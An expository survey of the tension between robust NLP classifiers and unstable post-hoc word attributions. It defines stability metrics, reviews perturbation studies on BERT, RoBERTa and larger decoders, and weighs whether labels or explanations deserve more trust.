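# Whether to trust robust NLP models or their post-hoc explanations when the two disagree

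## What it means for a robust model and its explanation to disagree

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a label directly from the millions of learned numbers that determine it. Developers therefore test whether the label stays the same when they change the wording slightly, and they use a separate method to score how much each word contributes to the label. Sometimes a slight change in wording leaves the label the same but changes the scores.

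Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, illustrate this with a sentiment classifier and a favourable film review. An attacker replaces a few words of the review with synonyms, and the classifier correctly labels both versions positive. The highest-scoring word is "clever" in the original but "cinema", which expresses no opinion, in the altered version. A tester who looked only at the labels would see nothing wrong. But on a negative review, the same classifier does not treat "pesky" as equivalent to "dull", and it gets the label wrong because of "cinema". The example is hypothetical, but the pattern has also been measured. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that word scores for BERT, a widely used language model, shift after paraphrase even when the label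 stays the same.

Some notation makes the situation precise. Let f be the classifier, x the original text and E(f, x) the explanation of the classifier's prediction on x. Let B(x) be the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of x (synonym swaps, typos, paraphrases) that the tester has decided to consider. The model and its explanation disagree when two conditions hold together:

- f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x);
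- the distance between E(f, x) and E(f, x′) is large for at least one x′ in B(x).

The first condition is robustness, and the second is a failure of stability. Many papers use "robust" for both predictions and explanations, so using "robustness" only for predictions and "stability" only for explanations helps avoid confusion. The tester has to choose what distance counts as "large" and defend that choice.

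A robust model can give a reworded text the same label while the explanation changes, because the label is a coarse summary of what the classifier computes. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, point out that rewording can change the output probabilities without changing the label. For example, if the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the label is still "positive". The explainers they study work from the probabilities, so their scores can change too.

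### How explainers score words

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced afterward by a separate method called the explainer. An explanation that gives each input word a score is an attribution. Four explainers appear often in work on text, and each defines a word's contribution differently.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the classifier near one text with a much simpler model. It makes many copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, using at most a fixed number of words and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model. If the probability of "positive" tends to drop in copies without "love",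 then "love" gets a large positive coefficient. Since the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can give somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME "fairly robust" to this noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model predictions under the name SHAP. Imagine revealing the words of a text to the classifier one at a time and noting how far the output moves as each word appears. The movement depends on which words are already visible, so the method averages over every possible order. For word i in a text of n words the result is

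φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other words and v(S) is the expected output when the classifier has only the words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the expected output with no words known. A four-word sentence has 16 sets of words to evaluate, but a twenty-word sentence has more than a million, so practical versions estimate the values from a sample. One of these, Kernel SHAP, does so with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, except that Lundberg and Lee derive the weights from the Shapley formula, where LIME's weights are a matter of judgement.

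Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network. A neural classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each of those numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline b, which for text can be an embedding of all zeros, and move in a straight line from b to the real input x, accumulating gradients on the way:

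IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the output of the network, and a word's score is the sum of the results over all the numbers in its embedding. The method uses gradients along the whole path from the baseline b to the input x because the gradient at the endpoint alone can mislead. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give x a score of zero, even though x alone produced the change. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives x a score of 1. In general the scores sum to F(x) − F(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method involves no random sampling, so it gives the same scores every time if the baseline and number of steps stay the same.

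Leave-one-out occlusion, the simplest of the four, deletes one word and measures how the classifier's output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, score a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erase it. A negative score means that the classifier does better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive snippet, "bonehead" scores −0.82 for one of their networks. If either of two words in a review is enough to secure the label, deleting them one at a time changes little, so occlusion gives both low scores. Shapley values avoid this because they also count the orderings in which the other word has yet to appear.

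All four methods must make some assumption to measure a word's importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between methods to choices that users seldom see, such as what replaces a missing word, what baseline the method compares against and which altered texts count as nearby. The choice of replacement matters a great deal for Shapley values. One can fill the gap with reference values, or average over the words likely to appear there given the rest of the sentence. The two procedures agree in general only if the words are statistically independent, and words in a sentence are not.

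### Robustness, tested and certified

A claim of robustness means little unless the reader knows its perturbation set, which is the set of changes to the input that the claim covers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give each word a list of permitted substitutes. The lists build on earlier work that takes up to eight near neighbours of the word, in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, and discards those that make the text much less probable under a language model. The perturbation set is then every combination of permitted substitutes. The median IMDB film review has 10³¹ variants, too many to test individually. A model that withstands all of them may still fail on typos or reordered clauses, which are outside the set.

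Definitions of robustness differ slightly. Jia and colleagues call a model robust on an example only if it labels every variant correctly. Under the condition f(x′) = f(x), a model is also robust if it gives a review and every rewording of it the same wrong label, so reports of robustness should include accuracy as well.

Tested robustness means that a search of the perturbation set found no variant that changes the label. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) shows how large that set can be, even for a short sentence. Allowing up to three typos in "you 've seen them a million times", each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard, produces 2,951 variants. An algorithm that searches for the most damaging variant may miss it. Trying all 2,951 would show whether any of them changes the label,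 but the number of variants grows too fast to do this for longer texts.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. Both teams use interval bound propagation, which encloses the embeddings of all the permitted variants in a simple geometric region, then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the values that any point in the region could produce. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted variant can change the prediction. The region also contains points that correspond to no actual text, so a model can be robust and still fail to get a certificate.

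Randomized smoothing, which *CluCERT* (2025) applies to large language models, is another way to obtain a certificate. It runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most probable label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the base classifier. An attribution computed for a single run of the base classifier therefore explains a different function, and its instability would tell us little about the smoothed classifier.

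Developers often try to make models robust through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. Huang and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum, choosing the model's parameters to minimize the average loss when each text is given the permitted alteration that causes the highest loss. For text, Chen and Ji describe the usual procedure as attacking the model, collecting the altered texts that cause errors, and training on them together with the originals. The objective doesn't include explanations, so a model can satisfy it perfectly while relying on one word in the original text and a different word in the altered one.

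### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is stable if it changes little under a stated set of input changes, but definitions differ on which input changes count. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition that measures how similar the explanations are for similar inputs, and another that requires an explanation to change minimally when unimportant features of the input vary a little. If a tester replaces "love" with "adore" and the explanation changes a lot, it is unstable under the first definition but may not be under the second, since "love" was probably the most important word in the sentence.

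Some measures also adjust for how much the input or the model's output changed. Relative input stability, which *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes, compares the change in the explanation with the change in the text. Relative output stability compares it with the change in the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities. If two explanations change by the same amount, the one accompanied by a larger change in logits counts as more stable under the output-based measure. Two testers using different measures could therefore reach different verdicts on the same classifier and explainer.

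Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with the input. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They ask instead for a weaker property, local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input. Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness and, separately, about whether a faithful explanation has to be stable.

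Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. An attribution that highlights "wonderful" in a positive review looks right even if the classifier relied on the director's name. Self-explanations, in which a language model generates a written reason for its answer, can also read well but misdescribe the computation.

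### Measuring the change on one sentence

Tang and colleagues illustrate a changed explanation with the sentence "I love classical music". A classifier labels it positive both before and after a small perturbation of the input, but the ranking of its words, from most to least important, changes from *love, classical, I, music* to *classical, music, love, I*.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree overall. It takes every pair of words, subtracts the number of pairs whose order reverses from the number whose order stays the same, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed rankings give −1. Four words make six pairs:

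| Order before | Order after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| love, classical | classical, love | reversed |
| love, I | love, I | kept |
| love, music | music, love | reversed |
| classical, I | classical, I | kept |
| classical, music | classical, music | kept |
| I, music | music, I | reversed |

Three pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. On average, knowing a pair's order in the first ranking doesn't help predict its order in the second.

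Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important words that the two explanations have in common. With k = 2, the sets are {love, classical} and {classical, music}, which share one word out of two, so the overlap is one half. With k = 3 it is two thirds, and with k = 4 it has to be 1, because the sentence has only four words. Reports of overlap should therefore state k, the formula, and preferably the length of the texts. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) instead divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sets together (the Jaccard similarity), which gives a top-2 overlap of one third here.

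The crudest measure is the top-word flip, which records only whether the most important word has changed. Here it changed from "love" to "classical". *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* includes a version of the flip rate that counts only texts whose predicted label stayed the same after the perturbation. This restriction is right for the present question because the explanation should change when the label does, and counting those cases would exaggerate the disagreement.

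All three measures use only the ranks of the words, not the size of their scores. If the top two words score 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change in the scores can swap them and count as a change of top word. In long texts, most pairs consist of words that hardly matter, so reshuffling those words can lower Kendall's tau even when the few decisive words keep their ranks. In their experiments, Tang and colleagues perturb the input by adding random noise to the embeddings, which leaves the words in place, so the two rankings contain the same items. Synonym swaps are harder to test because the tester must first decide to treat, for example, "love" and "adore" as one item. After a free paraphrase, there may be no sensible way to match the words.

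### Two cases that are easily confused with this one

An explanation can be stable and still alarm its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a reason for it. If "Posting" remained the top-ranked word however a post was reworded, the explanation would be implausible because it accurately described the model's shortcut, and the remedy would be to fix the data or the model. An unstable explanation is less useful because it doesn't identify a particular shortcut to fix.

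The other case involves two explainers and a single text. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where different methods explain the same prediction but produce different top words or orderings. The text and the model stay the same, so this disagreement is not evidence that the model treats similar texts differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which both answers are defensible. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders in which the numbers can be switched from baseline to input. In either order, the first switch leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so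 each number gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

A stability test can accidentally compare what are in effect two different explainers. If a tester explains the original text with one baseline and the altered text with another, or lets LIME draw a new random sample for each, part of the measured change will come from the explainer's settings. A fair comparison has to hold those settings fixed, or at least measure how much the scores vary when the text stays the same.

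### Where the conflict lies

A prediction assigns a label to a text, and an explanation describes how a model arrived at that label, so strictly speaking the two cannot contradict each other. For example, "this review is positive" and "the model relied mainly on a different word this time" can both be true.

Suppose a toy classifier gives a text 2 points for containing "clever" and 1 point for containing "cinema", and calls the text positive if the total is above zero. It scores "a clever piece of cinema" at 3 points, with "clever" as the most important word. Replacing "clever" with "astute", which scores no points, lowers the total to 1. The label is still positive, but "cinema" is now the most important word. Both explanations are faithful. The label is robust to this swap, but the classifier would also call "a dull piece of cinema" positive. Testing only synonyms of "clever" would not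 reveal this error, though the second explanation might lead a tester to suspect it.

The same disagreement can also occur when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose two words contribute almost equally, and the classifier treats the original and altered texts in the same way. Because LIME deletes words at random, it could rank one word first in the first run and the other first in the second. The tester would again see the top word change while the label stayed the same.

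The conflict is between the conclusions people draw from the label and from the explanation. A constant label suggests that the model responds to the meaning of the text and will continue to do so, but this depends on how well the perturbation set represents the texts the model will process in use. A changing explanation suggests that the model reaches the same label in different ways, but this depends on the explainer being faithful. Chen and Ji hold that a robust model should make the same predictions for the same reasons, but they expressly set aside whether the explainer is reliable. That question is hard to avoid, because Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the input.

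There are three main positions on what to do when a model's labels stay correct but its explanations change. The first is that a model which keeps the correct label under the relevant changes should be trusted within the tested range, whatever happens to its explanations. The second is that an unstable explanation counts against the model even when every label holds, because it may be the only visible sign of a weakness the tests missed. The third is that neither verdict is justified until someone finds out whether the instability comes from the model or from the explainer.

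## How often explanations change while predictions hold

Since 2021 several research groups have reworded texts, kept the versions that left the classifier's label unchanged, and measured how much the explanations changed. Most report large changes, but there are three things to check before accepting a figure. If the rewording changed the meaning of the text, a different explanation may be appropriate. If the label held but its probability dropped, the change in explanation may simply reflect that drop. And if the researchers discarded every version that changed the label, their results don't show that the model is robust, because robustness requires the label to hold over the whole perturbation set.

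### Searches for the most disruptive wording

The first measurements used encoder classifiers, which read a whole text at once and convert it into numbers, from which a small final layer computes the label. The best-known encoder is BERT. RoBERTa is a version of it with more extensive pre-training, and DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version. Many organizations have since moved to much larger language models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

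Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, tested DistilBERT, RoBERTa and an adversarially trained BERT model. They used integrated gradients and LIME to explain predictions on texts from SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and AG News (news stories in four categories). They replaced words with near neighbours of the same part of speech, discarded any version that changed the predicted label, and kept the version whose word scores differed most from the original scores. They compared the word rankings before and after the replacements using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They counted negative correlations as zero, so the averages slightly understate the change.

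These are the average correlations for integrated gradients on SST-2:

| Share of words changed | DistilBERT, most disruptive | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, most disruptive | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

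In the "random" columns, Sinha and colleagues picked among the permitted versions at random instead of searching for the most disruptive one. Changing up to a tenth of the words this way lowered DistilBERT's correlation from 1 to 0.80, and the search lowered it by a further 0.15, so much of the instability occurs without an adversary. The adversarially trained BERT had lower correlations, from 0.53 down to 0.14 under the search, but there was no ordinary BERT to compare it with, so we can't tell from this result what effect the training had.

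The LIME results are harder to interpret. On AG News, with up to 10% of words changed, DistilBERT's correlation was 0.65 with the search and 0.71 with random choices. Some of that drop may be LIME's own sampling noise, but Sinha and colleagues do not report how much its scores vary between runs on an unchanged text. For SST-2, their tables give identical numbers for the rank correlation and the overlap between the top halves of the rankings, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

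Replacing four words in an SST-2 sentence lowered DistilBERT's average confidence in the correct label from 0.97 to 0.82, so its output changed along with its explanation. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98, yet its word rankings changed almost as much as DistilBERT's. Of these two ordinary models, RoBERTa is therefore the better example of an explanation that changes while the prediction really holds.

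But many of the altered sentences no longer made sense. The search changed "it's a charming and often affecting journey" to "it's a dreamy and often effect nomad", which RoBERTa classified as positive with a confidence of 0.98. Such high confidence about a nonsensical sentence is doubtful evidence of robustness, and there is no correct explanation to compare the new word scores with. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged 131 for the original SST-2 sentences and about 287 for the most disruptive versions for DistilBERT.

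The experiment also did not establish that any of the models was robust. Sinha and colleagues adapted their search from TextFooler, an algorithm that looks for word swaps that change a model's predicted label. They discarded those swaps, so the label stayed constant in every remaining example, regardless of how robust the model was.

A later, larger study of the same kind, *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), tested six types of network, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five datasets. It covered three explainers: integrated gradients; saliency, which scores a word by the size of the gradient at the input itself; and attention, the weights with which some networks combine information from different words. The researchers replaced up to 40% of the words with synonyms chosen to change the explanation, requiring only that the predicted label stay the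 same. For every combination of model, dataset and explainer, the correlation between old and new scores fell well below its level under random synonym swaps. No type of network was clearly more stable than the others under saliency or integrated gradients, but attention was more stable in transformers, the family that includes BERT. Swaps chosen for one model and explainer also changed the scores from other models and explainers more than random swaps did, though less than swaps chosen for those models and explainers.

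One example is a news story about Romania offering the US military a base. The classifier labelled it "World" both before and after the word swaps, and the probability barely changed, from 0.99 to 0.97. But the correlation between the old and new word scores was −0.07, so the old scores were almost no help in predicting the new ones. However, one swap replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which makes it a story about a different politician.

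Such swaps were common. The most frequent replacements listed by Ivankay and colleagues included "goldman" for "reuters" in news stories and "cinematographic" for "movie" in film reviews. To measure how well the meaning was preserved, they used a separate network to turn the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, then took the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity mostly stayed above 0.7, but a story with the wrong name in it can still score well.

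### Dividing by the size of the change

A search that looks only for the largest change in the explanation treats a subtle rewording and a clumsy one alike. In a later paper, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, argued that an explanation which changes after a barely noticeable edit is less stable than one which changes only after a drastic edit. Their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

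k(x) = max [ d(E(f, x′), E(f, x)) / dₛ(x′, x) ],

where the maximum runs over nearby texts x′ that keep the label of x. The numerator is (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of word scores, so it runs from 0 for perfectly correlated scores to 1 for exactly opposite ones. In the main version the denominator is one minus the similarity of the two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea comes from the Lipschitz constant in mathematics, which bounds how fast a function can change relative to its input. A high k means low stability.

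One example is the text "press the delete key", from a negative review. Changing "press" to "hit" lowers the probability of "negative" only from 0.99 to 0.95, but gives a correlation of −0.05, so the numerator is (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525. The similarity is 0.98, so the denominator is about 0.02 and the ratio is about 26 (Ivankay and colleagues report 30 because of rounding). Their earlier search had changed "press" to "newspaper", which makes no sense here. That gives a correlation of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.8, so the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1 (they report 1.1, again because of rounding). Under the new measure, the "hit" example is rightly much stronger evidence of instability.

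To find better rewordings, the new search takes its candidates from a language model that predicts missing words from their context. For most combinations of model, dataset and explainer, k summed over the range of edit sizes was 30–50% higher than with the earlier search. It was 50–150% higher when the change in the text was measured by perplexity instead of similarity.

But a word that fits the context may not preserve the meaning. In a sports story about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger, the search changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team, but the similarity score was 0.97. Because k divides by the distance between the texts, a similarity measure that misses such errors makes the explanation look much less stable than it is. In another example, the label stayed "Sci/Tech" but its probability rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so the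 output changed there too.

The result also depends heavily on the explainer. *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five explainers on BERT and on a BiLSTM, an older type of network. The study drew 500 correctly classified texts from each of SST-2 and IMDB and searched, for each explainer, for the substitution that changed the explanation most while keeping the label. With one word changed in an SST-2 sentence, the average rank correlation for BERT was 0.80 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients, 0.64 for leave-one-out occlusion, 0.55 for SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and 0.48 for the plain gradient. For the BiLSTM, all five were between 0.75 and 0.81. On IMDB, BERT's correlations were between 0.79 and 0.92.

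BERT's explanations appeared far less stable when tested with only the plain gradient than with only LIME. Yang and colleagues allowed substitutions only between words that share the same basic units of meaning in a dictionary, but this also allowed "soccer action" to become "soccer behavior".

### The same text and a retrained model

Explanations can also differ when the text stays the same. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with identical data and settings produce slightly different networks. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in these starting values. They used four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (film-review sentences, whole film reviews, financial headlines and short biographies).

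The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. For those texts, Zafar and colleagues took the quarter of the words with the highest scores in each classifier and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one. The averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset were:

| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
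|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The trained classifiers agreed much more than by chance, since two random selections of a quarter of the words in a long text would have a Jaccard similarity of about 14%. But for integrated gradients, the similarity ranged from 35% for RoBERTa on financial headlines to 82% for the smaller BERT on film reviews.

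The "untrained" column is more troubling, since explanations of a classifier that has learned the task should look quite different from explanations of one that hasn't. With Kernel SHAP they usually did. With the three gradient-based explainers, explanations of the trained classifier resembled those of its twin and those of the untrained classifier about equally closely. Zafar and colleagues also found that deleting the words an explainer ranked highest changed an untrained classifier's label sooner than deleting random words did. However, they created the "untrained" classifier by resetting only the layers above the encoder, so the shared encoder could account for some of the similarity between the explanations.

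This study doesn't test rewordings, so it doesn't measure robustness or stability as defined above. It compares labels only, and two networks that agree on labels may still weigh the words differently, in which case both explanations could be right. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be one cause, for example when several words in a review praise the film. Whatever the cause, when a company retrains its classifier, the reasons it shows to users could change considerably even if the labels hardly change.

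### Ordinary edits and larger language models

Most users will make typos, drop words and rephrase things, but will never face an adversary who searches for the most disruptive synonym. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, published in April 2026 by a team at the software company Workday, measures the effect of these ordinary edits on six models. Two are encoders, BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). The other four are decoders, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time: Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. To use a decoder as a classifier, the team gave it the text with an instruction and recorded the probability of each possible label as the next token.

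The team used leave-one-out occlusion as the explainer, which works on any model that returns probabilities. For each model, they took 200 texts from each of SST-2, AG News and IMDB. They swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words and shuffled nearby words, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. They also translated each text into German and back. Across 64,800 comparisons, they recorded how often the most important word changed, which they call the flip rate.

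| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Average where the label held | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
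| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders, which is 73% lower. Among the decoders, the rate fell from 0.149 for the two smallest to 0.083 for the largest, a drop of 44%. Counting only cases where the label held makes little difference. The encoders kept their labels slightly more often than the decoders did, yet their top word changed in nearly half of those cases. The team report that in their own work on personnel and financial screening, auditors objected that correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag, but they give no figures.

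Flip rates were low under synonym replacement and back-translation, which mostly preserve meaning, at about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders. Deleting words gave a rate of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling them gave 0.692 and 0.221. The decoders' large advantage therefore comes almost entirely from typos, deletions and shuffling. Typos are the most worrying of these because people can easily read text that contains a few. If the six kinds of edit count equally, the averages imply a flip rate of roughly 0.6 for encoders under typos, although the heaviest setting alters one character in five, which would make a text hard for anyone to read.

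The 3% rate under random synonyms gives context for the earlier searches, which looked for worst-case swaps, many of which damaged the meaning. The measure here also recorded only changes in the top word, whereas a rank correlation falls when minor words trade places too. The team rounded down the number of words to edit, so at the 5% setting a review of fewer than 20 words did not change at all.

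Two details of the method make the comparison between encoders and decoders less certain. First, the team breaks ties for the top word by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, all the words tie. Under that rule, the first word would then rank top before and after many edits, and the model would look perfectly stable. This might often happen with large decoders, but the paper doesn't report how many ties occurred, and checking that the label held does not rule it out. Second, the printed formula compares the *position* of the top word, not the word itself. If the team computed it that way, deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even when the same word stayed on top.

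RoBERTa kept its label in essentially all of its 10,800 tests, including those that removed a fifth of the words from a one-sentence review. A classifier that gave every text the same label would do equally well. The paper doesn't report any model's accuracy on these datasets or mention training the encoders on them, so readers can't tell whether RoBERTa was robust or merely insensitive to its input.

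The comparison also lacks large encoders and small decoders. Its smallest decoder is 56 times the size of its larger encoder, so the team acknowledge that they can't tell whether architecture or size makes the difference. It includes no closed commercial models and nothing newer than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, so extending the trend to the strongest models of 2026 would be a guess.

The team checked a second explainer only on BERT, using 180 cases from SST-2. LIME's flip rate was 0.744, against 0.589 for occlusion. Yang and colleagues had found LIME more stable than occlusion on the same kind of model and the same dataset. The two studies used different edits and measures, but the conflict is a good reason not to call any explainer the stable one based on a single test.

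### Attributions that moved under a failed attack

The gap between labels and explanations also appears outside text. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) reports on classifiers that detect phishing pages and hostile network traffic from tables of numbers, such as the length of a web address or the count of packets. They included XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a random forest, which averages the outputs of its trees. The explainer was a version of SHAP made for trees.

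The first attack, ZOO, barely affected XGBoost. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack and averaged 0.980 over attacks of increasing size. Yet the same altered records changed the model's SHAP attributions, which looks like a clear case of a robust model with unstable explanations.

XGBoost appeared robust only because the ZOO attack was failing, and Rajhans and Khawarey call this robustness an artefact. ZOO makes tiny changes to each number to see which way the output moves, but a decision tree's output doesn't change until a number crosses one of its thresholds. The attack therefore got no signal and pushed the records in more or less random directions. Under a stronger attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that work, XGBoost's average accuracy fell to 0.362 on the phishing data and to between 0.299 and 0.460 on the three other datasets.

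The evidence supports a narrower finding, that changes too weak to alter XGBoost's label can still alter its attributions. But accuracy depends only on labels, and the scores behind them may well have changed. A tree's SHAP values can change only if an input value crosses a threshold, which usually changes the tree's score too.

The size of the movement is also uncertain. Rajhans and Khawarey measure stability with an index that compares the average movement of the attributions, across attacks of different sizes, with the movement under the largest attack. XGBoost scored 0.111 on the phishing data, meaning the average movement was 89% of the movement under the largest attack, so small changes to a record disturbed the attributions nearly as much as large ones. The index doesn't measure whether either disturbance was big enough to mislead an analyst. Under ZOO, XGBoost scored lower than the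 random forest on all four datasets, but when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, it scored lower with every seed on only one dataset.

As with the reworded sentences, some of the altered records no longer described anything real. The attacks changed each number independently, so a network record could end up with packet and byte counts that no real traffic could produce together.

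## The case for trusting the robust model

A company that sorts customer reviews by sentiment uses the labels and may never show anyone an explanation. Suppose the labels hold under every rewording its engineers try, while the top-scoring words keep changing. The engineers can defend the classifier with a short argument:

1. A robustness test observes the labels, which are what people rely on.
2. An explanation comes from a second, approximate model of the classifier, and that model makes errors of its own.
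3. When a direct measurement conflicts with an approximation, the direct measurement should govern.
4. Therefore people should trust the robust model within the tested range, even if its explanations are unstable.

The argument depends only on the claim that a changed explanation is worse evidence about future labels than the labels themselves, so explanations can still have some value. Research on explanation methods gives this claim some support. Zafar and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations can look much the same whether or not the classifier has learned its task. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper, describes explanation methods as unreliable, highly sensitive to arbitrary design choices or misused in practice. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that many of these methods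 risk adding uncertainty of their own.

### Results before reasons in medicine

Writers on medical AI have developed the argument furthest. They mostly discuss diagnosis and risk prediction, but much of their reasoning carries over to text. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, set out the argument before answering it. On this view, the main goal is an intervention that works, even if nobody understands why, and controlled trials are the way to test whether it works. Medicine already accepts such interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood.

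Relying on plausible reasons can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its reasoning is easier to follow could make a similar mistake and harm the patients whose disease the model misses.

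The view sets a high standard of evidence. Developers must state the exact task, test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real use, and find the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. They must then compare it with current practice in a prospective trial and keep auditing it after release. A classifier whose labels stay the same when words are replaced with synonyms has met only a small part of this standard.

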